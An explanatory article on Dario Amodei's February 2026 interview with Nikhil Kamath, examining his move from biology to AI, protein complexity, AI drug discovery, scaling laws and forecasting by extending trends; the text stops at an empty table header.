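# Dario Amodei's "AI tsunami" interview with Nikhil Kamath, February 2026

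## The interview, the two speakers and the setting

On 24 February 2026 the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath released a video interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American artificial intelligence company Anthropic, as an episode of his podcast *People by WTF*. It runs for a little over 68 minutes, according to Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a page of video data and machine-written notes that takes its title from the episode. Amodei himself made the comparison to a tsunami. He thought AI models were close to human-level intelligence, and that people who could see the wave on the horizon were telling themselves it was a trick of the light. The comparison took up only a few lines of the conversation, which also covered jobs, start-ups, consciousness, corporate power and the future of India's software industry.

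Amodei trained in physics and biophysics, moved into AI research at the Chinese internet company Baidu and then at Google, and joined OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, a few months after it started. He was vice president of research there, according to Afifi-Sabet (2026) in *Either you betray your values, or you become irrelevant*. He left to start Anthropic. Seven people, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, founded it in 2021, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in its introduction to a talk by Daniela. By the time of the interview, he had published two essays of about thirty pages each, *Machines of Loving Grace* on the good AI could do and *The Adolescence of Technology* on what could go wrong. Kamath had read both and asked what had turned him from an optimist into a sceptic in two years. Amodei answered that he had held both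 views all along and had needed a year to write each one down.

In his note to the episode, Kamath describes himself as co-founder of Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, and of Gruhas, an investment firm. He grew up in the south of Bangalore, officially Bengaluru, where the two men met. He is not a programmer, and told Amodei that he had hired a developer to teach him for a couple of hours a day. He hosts two shows with similar names, *WTF is* and *People by WTF*, which is why Fortune (2026) named the wrong one when it reported on the interview the day it came out. His guests tend to run large companies or manage large sums of money. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast People by WTF* lists Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, in June 2025. Elon Musk appeared that November, as The Morung Express' *Elon Musk features in new teaser of Nikhil Kamath's upcoming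 podcast episode* reported, and NDTV's *Nikhil Kamath Podcast* lists the investor Ray Dalio in December.

### Anthropic in February 2026

Anthropic makes Claude, an AI assistant. Anyone can use it through a website or an app, but companies provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Raises $30 Billion at a $380 Billion Valuation*. Its best-known product for businesses was Claude Code, which writes and edits computer programs. Cowork, a newer product, offered the same technology through an easier interface for people who do not code.

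In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), Kamath tells Amodei that Anthropic is worth "400 billion or 380 billion", has raised 35 billion and does "15 billion of revenue". The better source is the funding announcement of 12 February, in which Anthropic (2026) reported raising $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, including the new cash. Kamath's lower valuation figure matches this exactly. His 35 billion is close to the size of that single round, but the announcement doesn't give a total for all rounds to compare it with.

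His revenue figure needs more care because Anthropic reported $14 billion of *run-rate* revenue, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year. The company said this rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. If sales had grown smoothly tenfold over a year to reach that rate, actual revenue for the year would have been only about $5.5 billion. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) repeated the company's numbers from the announcement, so it does not independently confirm them.

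According to the announcement, more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, up from a dozen two years before, and Claude Code alone was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year. These figures were soon out of date. By June, Bloomberg had released the film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026). The next funding round, listed in FeedBagel's *Anthropic Raises $30 Billion in Series G Funding at $380 Billion Valuation*, raised $65 billion at that $965 billion valuation, with annualized revenue of $47 billion.

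### Models, agents and APIs

Claude is a series of language models, which are programs that predict text. To make one, developers run books, web pages and computer code through a very large network of adjustable numbers, and keep adjusting the numbers until the network is good at guessing what comes next. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. All this takes an enormous amount of calculation, which the industry calls *compute*, on specialised chips in data centres.

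A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones are released. Amodei told Kamath that a new model came out every two or three months. Anthropic's newest in mid-February was Claude Opus 4.6, released about a week before the company announced its funding.

An *agent* is a model that uses tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out tasks with many steps, whereas a chatbot stops after replying to a message. An agent might open a file, run a program, read the error and try again. Kamath had installed an agent called OpenClaw on a small Apple computer and connected it to the messaging service Telegram, so that he could text it to move files or do jobs on a remote server.

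The last term is *API*, short for application programming interface. Here it means the paid connection through which another company's software sends requests to a model and gets answers. A start-up can use one to build a product for lawyers without training its own model, and the lawyers may never learn whose model they are using. Kamath mentioned friends at Harvey, a legal AI company in New York, who had built on OpenAI's models this way and did not know how easily OpenAI could do the same work. Much of his questioning of Amodei was about whether a small Indian company in that position could survive.

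### The visit and the date of the recording

Amodei was on his second trip to India. His first was in October 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would open an office in Bengaluru in early 2026. On 11 October he met Prime Minister Narendra Modi in New Delhi. According to the official account from PMIndia (2025), they discussed Anthropic's expansion and the spread of its coding tool in India.

Anthropic (2026) announced the opening of the office on Monday 16 February 2026, the day it opened. Amodei was also listed to appear in the city at the Anthropic Builder Summit, an invitation-only afternoon for developers and founders. The Indian government's five-day AI Impact Summit began in New Delhi that Monday. Nolan (2026), in *AI investments surge in India as tech leaders convene for Delhi summit*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and the French president Emmanuel Macron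 among the participants and says more than 20 heads of state and government were expected. Business Today (2026) reported Amodei's speech there on 19 February. Kamath announced the podcast on 22 February, promising what AllMind's *Nikhil Kamath announces upcoming podcast with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* calls a "no script conversation", and released a teaser containing the tsunami line. The full episode followed two days later.

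The recording date is not public. Amodei says it has been "three, three and a half months" since his October visit, which taken literally would mean late January. But Kamath already knows the $380 billion valuation, which Anthropic announced on 12 February. Unless he had heard the figure early, as an investor might, they spoke between that date and the release of the teaser on the 22nd, and Amodei was counting loosely. Business Today (2026) reports that Amodei was in Bengaluru for the Builder Summit on the 16th. Neither man mentions Amodei's speech in New Delhi, so the most likely dates are 16 to 18 February, before he gave it, though a stop in Bengaluru afterwards would also fit the evidence.

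### What they talked about, and how

Kamath began with Amodei's years in biology and his break with OpenAI, then asked him to explain scaling laws, the measured regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and compute. They went on to discuss the power of AI companies, whether Amodei's humility was sincere, regulation, the two essays, and research on what goes on inside the models. The tsunami remark came at this point, before the twenty-third minute. Kamath then described his own experiments with Claude, and they discussed how well such a system can come to know its user and whether Anthropic would have to build its own email and chat. He returned to trust, then asked whether an AI could be conscious. The second half was more practical, covering India's IT services companies, whether AI will surpass people at everything, what a founder could still build, what a 25-year-old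 should study, and whether people who hand over their thinking will get stupider. They then discussed freely available Chinese models, data centres, biotechnology as an investment and how a beginner learns to use Claude Code. Amodei ended by saying he believes anyone can predict a good deal of the future by extending a simple curve.

Kamath interviewed Amodei as an investor and with a particular audience in mind. He said he was speaking to "the aspiring entrepreneur in India", and later to listeners aged 20 or 25 who were choosing a college or a trade. He asked which industries had a tailwind and which single stock Amodei would buy with a hundred dollars. Amodei declined to name a stock, saying he knew too much about too many public companies. Both men had business interests in the subject. Kamath volunteered that he was putting money into an Indian data centre company and that his praise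 of stock markets might sound self-serving, and Amodei was in town to open an office and win customers.

Kamath pressed Amodei hardest on motive and money. He suggested that regulation would protect the companies already in the lead, and that an AI executive who warns about AI resembles a rich man who says capitalism is bad. When Amodei argued that IT firms could survive on their relationships with clients, Kamath answered, "I don't know if I buy that fully." He challenged the technical forecasts much less. After the tsunami passage, the boldest claim in the interview, he moved on to his own attempts at coding without asking what "the level of human intelligence" meant or when the tsunami would arrive, and Amodei never named a year.

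### How far to trust the text

The Singju Post's transcript covers the whole conversation and is good enough to show what each man argued and in what order. It is less reliable for exact wording, because an editor has tidied the speech. Fortune quotes Amodei on the concentration of power as saying "I would say almost overnight, almost by accident", but the transcript omits "I would say". In the transcript, he tells Kamath that mRNA vaccines were having trouble in the United States "for unfortunate reasons". Stellar Moments' *The AI Tsunami Is Here and Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a separate account of the episode, has "for dumb reasons", which is probably closer to what he said, since editors are more likely to soften a speaker's language than to make it harsher.

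Sources differ even on the wording of the famous tsunami sentence. In the transcript, the tsunami is "so close we can see it on the horizon". TeamDay's *Dario Amodei* includes the horizon but omits "so close", and Telecomlive's *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath's podcast has Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warning*, which quotes the teaser, has neither. The meaning is preserved, because in both longer versions Amodei calls the models "so close" to human intelligence one sentence earlier. But anyone relying on the exact wording would need to check it against the video.

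The transcript's worst errors are in names. It has "LTPT" for the LTBT, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects most of its board. OpenClaw appears correctly and then, within a sentence, as "OpenCloud", while its earlier name, Clawdbot, appears as "Claudebot". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a machine-made transcript of Amodei's summit speech, also gets names wrong. It is dated five days too early and calls Irina Ghose, the head of Anthropic's Indian business, "Ireina Gos".

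Summaries of the interview can mislead readers more than spelling errors do. According to Kamath's own blurb, Amodei argues that "coding is a dying skill" and calls the concentration of power in AI "a massive problem". In the conversation, Amodei said that coding was going away first, but immediately rephrased this as models *doing* the coding first. He said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power. The blurb also says that Anthropic "secretly" withheld an early Claude, a decision Amodei described as public and well documented. Flecto's notes are less accurate still. According to them, he defended closed models as a safety chokepoint against the spread of open ones. He made no such argument to Kamath in either the transcript or Stellar Moments' account. When asked about open models, he talked about inflated test scores and about customers who want the best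 model and care little what it costs.

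## Why Amodei left biology for AI

Amodei told Kamath that he was originally a biologist, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He had moved from physics into biophysics because he wanted to understand living things well enough to cure disease. At Stanford's medical school he looked for protein biomarkers, proteins whose presence or amount can reveal an illness such as cancer. As he learned more about proteins, he was "starting to despair that it was too complicated for humans to understand".

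Around then he noticed AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised objects in photographs much better than rival programs. Neural networks are webs of simple adjustable units loosely modelled on brain cells. Amodei thought such networks had something in common with the brain but could grow larger, and might eventually learn to do biology. He left academia to work for the AI researcher Andrew Ng at Baidu, then spent a year at Google.

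### How well the story holds up

The dates are about right. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, reports that he joined Baidu in November 2014, spent ten months at Google and reached OpenAI in 2016. He told Kamath that he "basically led all of research there for several years", though he did not start in that role. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2025 that he joined OpenAI as safety research lead, and he rose from there before leaving in December 2020 over how the company was run.

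Amodei did not tell Kamath about his father, who died of a rare illness. Big Technology dates the death to 2006 and says it led Amodei to switch his graduate work at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology. Within four years, a new treatment had turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Bloomberg Businessweek says his father died when Amodei was a teenager, but Amodei, who was born in 1983, was at least 22 in 2006. The 2006 date is more likely because it fits his change of field and because he discussed the death with Big Technology himself.

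At Princeton, Amodei studied the retina because it was nervous tissue small enough to record almost completely. The Hertz Foundation (2012) gave him a prize for his thesis, in which he recorded more than 200 cells in a patch half a millimetre square. The announcement also says he had been involved with a start-up, Applied Proteomics, and hoped to found his own company within a few years. He told Kamath he had been aiming to become a professor, though he may well have wanted both.

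Amodei's path was less simple than in the interview, where he despairs of biology and then turns to AI. His sister told Bloomberg Businessweek that he became interested in AI in college, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, the computer scientist Emma Pierson recalls meeting him at Stanford one autumn 15 years earlier to discuss their shared dream of using AI to detect cancer. If she is counting exactly, that was 2011, a year before AlexNet. So Amodei probably already hoped that AI would help biology, and AlexNet persuaded him that AI was starting to work.

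### How one gene becomes thousands of proteins

The complexity Amodei described to Kamath builds up in stages. To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene, a stretch of DNA, into RNA, then cuts some pieces out of the copy and joins the rest. Different cells can keep different pieces, which is called alternative splicing, so one gene can produce several versions of a protein. The cell then builds the protein, a chain of smaller units called amino acids, and often attaches chemical groups to it at particular sites. Amodei's example was phosphorylation, the attachment of a phosphate group, which can switch a protein on or off. Finally, the protein binds to other proteins, and what it does may depend on which ones.

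Suppose a gene has 5 splice forms, each with 10 sites that are either modified or not. Each splice form then has 2^10 = 1,024 possible modification patterns, which makes 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 possible forms of one protein. If each form can also bind to any combination of three partners, there are 8 times as many possibilities, or 40,960. In a New York Times podcast the same month, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, Amodei added that a researcher also has to know how much of a protein there is in a particular part of the cell.

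These are counts of possible forms. A real cell may contain only a handful of the 5,120, because one modification often depends on another, but we can't tell which ones from the gene alone. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Parag Mallick, who supervised Amodei at Stanford, says in SelectScience's *Single-molecule proteomics platform reveals biology's hidden players* that a cell contains potentially millions of different entities. Mallick co-founded a company that sells a new way to measure them, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

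### What a mass spectrometer can see

Amodei's main instrument at Stanford was the mass spectrometer, which sorts charged molecules by the ratio of their mass to their charge. Researchers usually begin by cutting the proteins in a sample into short chains called peptides. The machine measures the peptides, breaks some of them apart and measures the fragments. Software then uses these measurements to work out the sequence of amino acids. A phosphate group adds a known amount of mass, so the machine can often detect one on a peptide. *Improving Precursor Selectivity in Data-Independent Acquisition Using Overlapping Windows* (Amodei, Egertson and colleagues, 2019) says that one run can detect tens of thousands of peptides. But the usual method mostly measures peptides from the most plentiful proteins and misses many other proteins.

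Cutting up the proteins also destroys information. If a protein has two sites that end up on different peptides, and the machine detects a modification at each site half the time, the readings would be the same whether half the proteins carried both modifications and half carried neither, or every protein carried exactly one. With ten sites on ten peptides, the researcher gets ten percentages and has to guess which of the 1,024 patterns produced them. Some laboratories measure whole proteins instead, but they can handle far fewer at a time.

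Amodei's published work at Stanford dealt with a narrower problem. Some methods break up everything within a wide window of mass-to-charge values at once to avoid missing the rarer peptides, but this mixes up the fragments. A peptide and its modified form can easily fall in the same window. *An Instrument-Independent Demultiplexing Method for Computationally Improving the Specificity of Data-Independent Acquisition* (Amodei, Egertson and colleagues, 2013) proposed shifting the windows by half their width on every second pass. A fragment from a peptide at 875 then appears in the window from 860 to 880 and in the shifted window from 870 to 890, so the peptide must lie between 870 and 880. They checked 61 yeast peptides and found that 16 had serious interference, which the method removed.

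The 2019 paper, published when Amodei had been at OpenAI for more than two years, applied the method to yeast treated with a drug that extends its life, and reported no cancer biomarker. The method and the retinal sensor he co-invented at Princeton were both better ways to measure, so his career in biology is evidence that poor instruments were holding the field back at least as much as limited minds. Instruments have improved since. AZoLifeSciences' *Next-Generation Mass Spectrometry Reveals How DIA Deepens Proteome Coverage* (2026) reports that the newest machines detect far more proteins. But in *Dynamic Quadrupole Selection to Associate Precursor Masses with MS/MS Products*, Mertz, Serrano and colleagues (2025) were still working on how to separate the overlapping signals.

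### From complexity to AI

Amodei argues that biology is held back because it is too complicated for human minds. Neural networks, unlike brains, can be made larger, and they can learn the work that biologists do. A large enough network might therefore solve problems that people can't. He qualified this conclusion with a "maybe" and described it to Kamath as what he had thought at the time.

Amodei told Big Technology that understanding biology would need "hundreds, thousands of human researchers". McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, counts more than 500,000 life scientists in the United States alone, so a shortage of people can't be the whole problem. It is more plausible that no one person knows enough to make all the useful connections. Amodei's best example in his essay is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists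 had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. CRISPR does show that knowledge can lie unused for decades, but it was chosen with hindsight, and we can't infer from it how many other discoveries need a clever idea rather than a better instrument.

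In 2012, the claim that networks could learn biology went far beyond the evidence, which was a program that labelled photographs. The claim is much more plausible now. In 2021, Google DeepMind used its AlphaFold system to release predicted shapes for the proteins in the human body, and the work on AlphaFold won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But Transformer's *Why AI Won't Cure Cancer Anytime Soon* (2026) argues that this was one of the easiest problems in biology for AI. Decades of laboratory work had produced a large, clean set of known protein shapes for AI to learn from, and scientists already had ways to check the answers. Nothing similar exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases.

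Amodei's argument also assumes that thinking is scarcer than data, an assumption he didn't mention to Kamath and that most critics dispute. McCarty points out that biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene put into a bacterium will make a working protein. They have to try it, and preparing the DNA can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day, regardless of how intelligent the researcher is. Transformer adds that measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so nobody can watch the same tumour cell evolve. A trial that measures whether patients are still free of cancer after five years takes at least five years.

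Amodei had granted much of this in 2024. His essay lists the speed of experiments, poor data and biology's complexity as the main limits on what intelligence can do in the field, with clinical trials as a further one. He gave his own mass spectrometry data as an example of noisy, incomplete data. He replied that critics imagine AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that also designs experiments, directs people and robots to run them, and invents new instruments. He predicted that this would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others. The 5 to 10 years start only when there is AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, working in millions of copies, so the lack of cures in 2026 does not refute his prediction.

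The reply is a good one for laboratory research, where a better instrument can make up for a shortage of data, but it is weaker for trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that very effective ones go through quickly, as the Covid vaccines did in nine months. Those trials, however, could finish quickly because so many people were catching Covid. Trials of a drug for a disease that develops over years can't finish that quickly unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome, and finding one also takes data from trials.

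### The biotech forecast

Late in the interview, Amodei said he expected AI to drive a renaissance in the biotechnology industry. His instinct was that "we're about to cure a lot of diseases". Asked to be more specific, he chose treatments that are "more programmable and adaptive". His examples were mRNA vaccines, peptide drugs and perhaps cell therapies such as CAR-T, in which doctors take cells from a patient, genetically engineer them to attack a particular cancer and put them back.

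His reason was clearest for peptides. Most pills contain small molecules, and he said that chemists who improve one property of a small molecule tend to make another worse. Peptides, he said, have an "almost digital property" because chemists can swap one amino acid at a time. With 20 common amino acids to choose from, there are about ten trillion possible peptides that are ten amino acids long, and each differs from 190 others by a single swap. This makes it easy to search step by step, but the results can still be unpredictable because one swap can change a peptide's shape and several properties with it. The gut also tends to digest peptides, so patients usually have to inject them. Even so, most of the GLP-1 drugs, which Amodei credits in his essay with huge progress against obesity and diabetes, are peptides.

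The AI-designed drug that has come closest to approval, however, is a small molecule. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that commonly kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico used AI both to choose the target protein, TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Going from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

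Early results in patients were promising. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a Phase 2a trial in China that assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that lung capacity, measured as the air a patient can forcibly breathe out, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. But each group had only about 18 people, and side effects included liver toxicity.

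Phase 3, the large trial that regulators normally require before approval, is meant to settle whether the benefit is real. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of this phase on 7 July. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports a plan to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each. The company planned to enrol the first patient in September and the last by November 2028. It hopes to have first results by December 2029 and approval by September 2030. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI speeds up the work until there is a candidate drug, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

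Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the drug will have taken nearly eleven years even if everything goes to plan. AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years, or roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time a conventional project would have needed. Even if the design work had taken no time, the drug would still have taken more than nine years.

That is a serious problem for anyone expecting quick cures, but less of one for Amodei's longer forecast. If AI can produce many good candidates at once, and fewer of them fail, many more drugs could arrive each year even though each still takes a decade. Rentosertib is not enough evidence to tell whether this will happen, because it is a single drug, designed with specialised systems years before anything like a virtual biologist existed. When Transformer published its article in 2026, no drug labelled as AI-discovered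 had reached the market. Amodei had just written that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

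## Scaling laws and forecasting by extending a trend

Amodei's hopes for biology depend on AI models continuing to improve. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he told Kamath that he saw the first signs of this in 2019, when OpenAI was working on GPT-2, an early language model. Models got better with more data and compute, and the improvement was regular enough to describe with simple equations, which became known as scaling laws.

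Kamath asked for a simple explanation, and Amodei compared training a model to a chemical reaction, such as a fire, which stops if one of its ingredients runs short. For AI, the ingredients are data, compute and model size, meaning the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model. When these are combined in proportion, he said, "what you get out is intelligence". Kamath asked what intelligence was, and Amodei answered with testable abilities: translating, writing code and answering questions about a story.

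### What the laws measure

Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, which is narrower than intelligence. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to every possible next word. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that probability was 50%, the error is 0.69, and if it was 10%, the error is 2.30. The average error over a large amount of text is called the *loss*, and a lower loss means better predictions.

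Amodei was one of the OpenAI researchers who worked out how the loss falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in each of the three ingredients. Some of these trends held over a range of more than ten million to one, while details such as the depth of the network made little difference. For compute, the relation is roughly:

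loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. At that rate, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 2020 paper also recommended that model size grow as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this gave large models too little data, and that size and data should grow at about the same rate. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion words and word pieces. With about the same compute, it outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times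 as many parameters but less than a quarter of the data.

### Where the comparison works

Gopher is a good example of what Amodei meant by proportion. It was a large model trained on too little text, and DeepMind got a better model from the same amount of compute by training a smaller one on more text. If developers keep enlarging a model without adding training text, the gains shrink until the lack of data limits the model.

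The comparison is misleading about quantity. Twice as much wood and air makes roughly twice as much heat, but doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. Developers have kept up the pace of improvement by multiplying their budgets, which they can do only while investors and customers are willing to pay.

It also treats the loss and intelligence as the same thing. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was much more capable. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from what it did after the models had learned to predict text. The loss may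 look flat partly because the code sample was small and OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during those years.

Loss is still useful to the people training models, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. But nobody knows how to tell from a given loss whether a model will be able to write a novel or run a laboratory. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. This matters for the tsunami comparison because the curve doesn't show where AI would reach human level.

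### Is it "pretty close to pure scaling"?

Amodei told Kamath that there had been "a few modifications" to the recipe, such as reinforcement learning, but that progress was "pretty close to pure scaling". One way to test this is to measure how much less compute a developer needs each year to get the same result.

Within months of the scaling paper, Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI also published a measurement of progress from better methods. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that matching AlexNet, the 2012 program that had impressed Amodei, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Brown was also an author of the scaling paper.

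The more recent estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is much higher, with efficiency improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, the same result would need 1/216 of the compute after three years. If a company also quadrupled its training compute every year, better methods would account for slightly more than half of the combined growth. The estimate depends on combining the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Better training text also saves compute, so some of the gain may come from one of Amodei's three ingredients.

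Anthropic's own account makes his remark harder to defend. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 paper with Sam McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was less than outsiders had generally estimated. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

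Amodei's remark holds up better when read more loosely. He may have meant that developers train one general system and make it larger, rather than building a separate system for each ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) makes a similar argument for OpenAI: most techniques *harness* intelligence that comes from the simple process of learning to predict a very large body of text. Methods are also hard to separate from scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones. In its invented example, a design that saves 10% at a small scale gives a fourfold gain at a scale 100,000 times larger, so the better method is of little benefit without the compute.

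Even on this reading, reinforcement learning was a bigger change than Amodei suggested. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's index of many tests began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, companies turned to reinforcement learning and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer looks at each company separately and finds that progress sped up at OpenAI in 2024 but at Anthropic only in late 2025. Each sped up once, by about the same amount. The writer suggests that this happened when each company scaled up reinforcement learning. The timing fits, although others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help write its code.

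### Data from trial and error

Amodei gave reinforcement learning a larger role later in the interview. Kamath had asked whether countries would start charging Anthropic more for data, which he compared to a restaurant's vegetables. Amodei replied that "static data", such as web pages, was becoming less important, and that more of the data now came from the model's own attempts at mathematics problems and programming tasks, which he called "dynamic data".

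Suppose a model tries a programming exercise 100 times and passes the tests 8 times. The developers then adjust the model to make the steps it took in those 8 attempts more likely. Developers need a steady supply of tasks that are hard but not impossible, because a model has no success to learn from if it always fails and little left to learn if it always passes. They also need a reliable way to mark the answers. This is easier in mathematics and programming than in work like writing a business plan, where the quality of an answer is a matter of judgement and may take years to become clear.

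This changes the chemical comparison, because a developer can now use compute to make more data. Running out of text on the web therefore need not stop progress. But someone still has to create the tasks and the marking schemes, so these may become scarce instead. Ordinary text also remains important. Raschka describes the first stage of training as giving a model its knowledge, and later training as letting it use that knowledge. He expects further gains from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include in the text.

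### The break with OpenAI

Amodei said that he and his co-founders were convinced at OpenAI that scaling would work, which many people inside and outside the company did not believe. They argued for it to OpenAI's leaders. When Kamath pointed out that OpenAI had taken the same path, Amodei answered that "we succeeded" in persuading them.

His other conviction was about safety. He said that if these systems were going to match the human brain, the economic, geopolitical and safety consequences would be enormous, and "we better get this right". OpenAI talked about getting it right, but he was not convinced that it had "a real and serious conviction". He decided that arguing with someone else's vision was pointless and that people who shared a different one should build it. Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, became co-founders of Anthropic.

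So they did not leave because OpenAI rejected scaling. Their belief in scaling made the disagreement over safety more urgent, because it meant very powerful systems might arrive sooner than most people expected. This is one side's account, though, and Amodei gave Kamath no example of an OpenAI decision he had opposed. OpenAI's recent conduct is some evidence in the company's favour. It published its losses first, even though this helped its competitors, and Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's curve twelve days later. This conduct is better evidence about OpenAI in 2026 than about the company Amodei left in 2020.

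### "Predict the future for free"

Kamath's last question was what Amodei knew that Kamath and his audience did not. Amodei said he didn't know that many things, but over ten years he had repeatedly seen people dismiss a conclusion because it seemed too strange, when "just extrapolating the simple curve" led to it. He said it was almost as if "you can predict the future for free". He added that extrapolating this way took some empirical knowledge and intuition as well as logic, and that anyone should be able to do it.

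Anyone can extend the curve only if it is public, and the losses of the leading models were secret when Amodei spoke. OpenAI published its figures nine months later, and Anthropic followed in December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last well ahead of the company's best released model. Executives see such results before anyone else, so their forecasts may come true partly because of what they had already seen. Outsiders did have test scores, which were enough to show that progress was fast.

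Extending a trend also works only if its causes continue, and the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models shows how suddenly they can change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right answer grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Anyone who extended the curve in January 2026 would have underestimated the next few months' improvement by a factor of seven.

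The new line may be no safer to extend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the curve should flatten once the company has caught up. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects the opposite, at least for capabilities, because progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI does more of the research on algorithms. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, and we can't tell from the curve alone which is right.

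Even steady progress can look uneven in test scores. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's ability and the test's difficulty. If ability rises in equal steps from well below the test's difficulty to well above it, the scores might be 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Extending a straight line through the first two scores would give 22% for the next one, and extending a line through the middle scores would soon give a score above 100%.

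Small errors in the slope also grow quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' ability was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a likely range of 0.45 to 0.67. They used this to estimate how long a task, in human working time, AI could complete by October 2028. Their central forecast was 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive because it left out whatever was driving the trend.

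### How the forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

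| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
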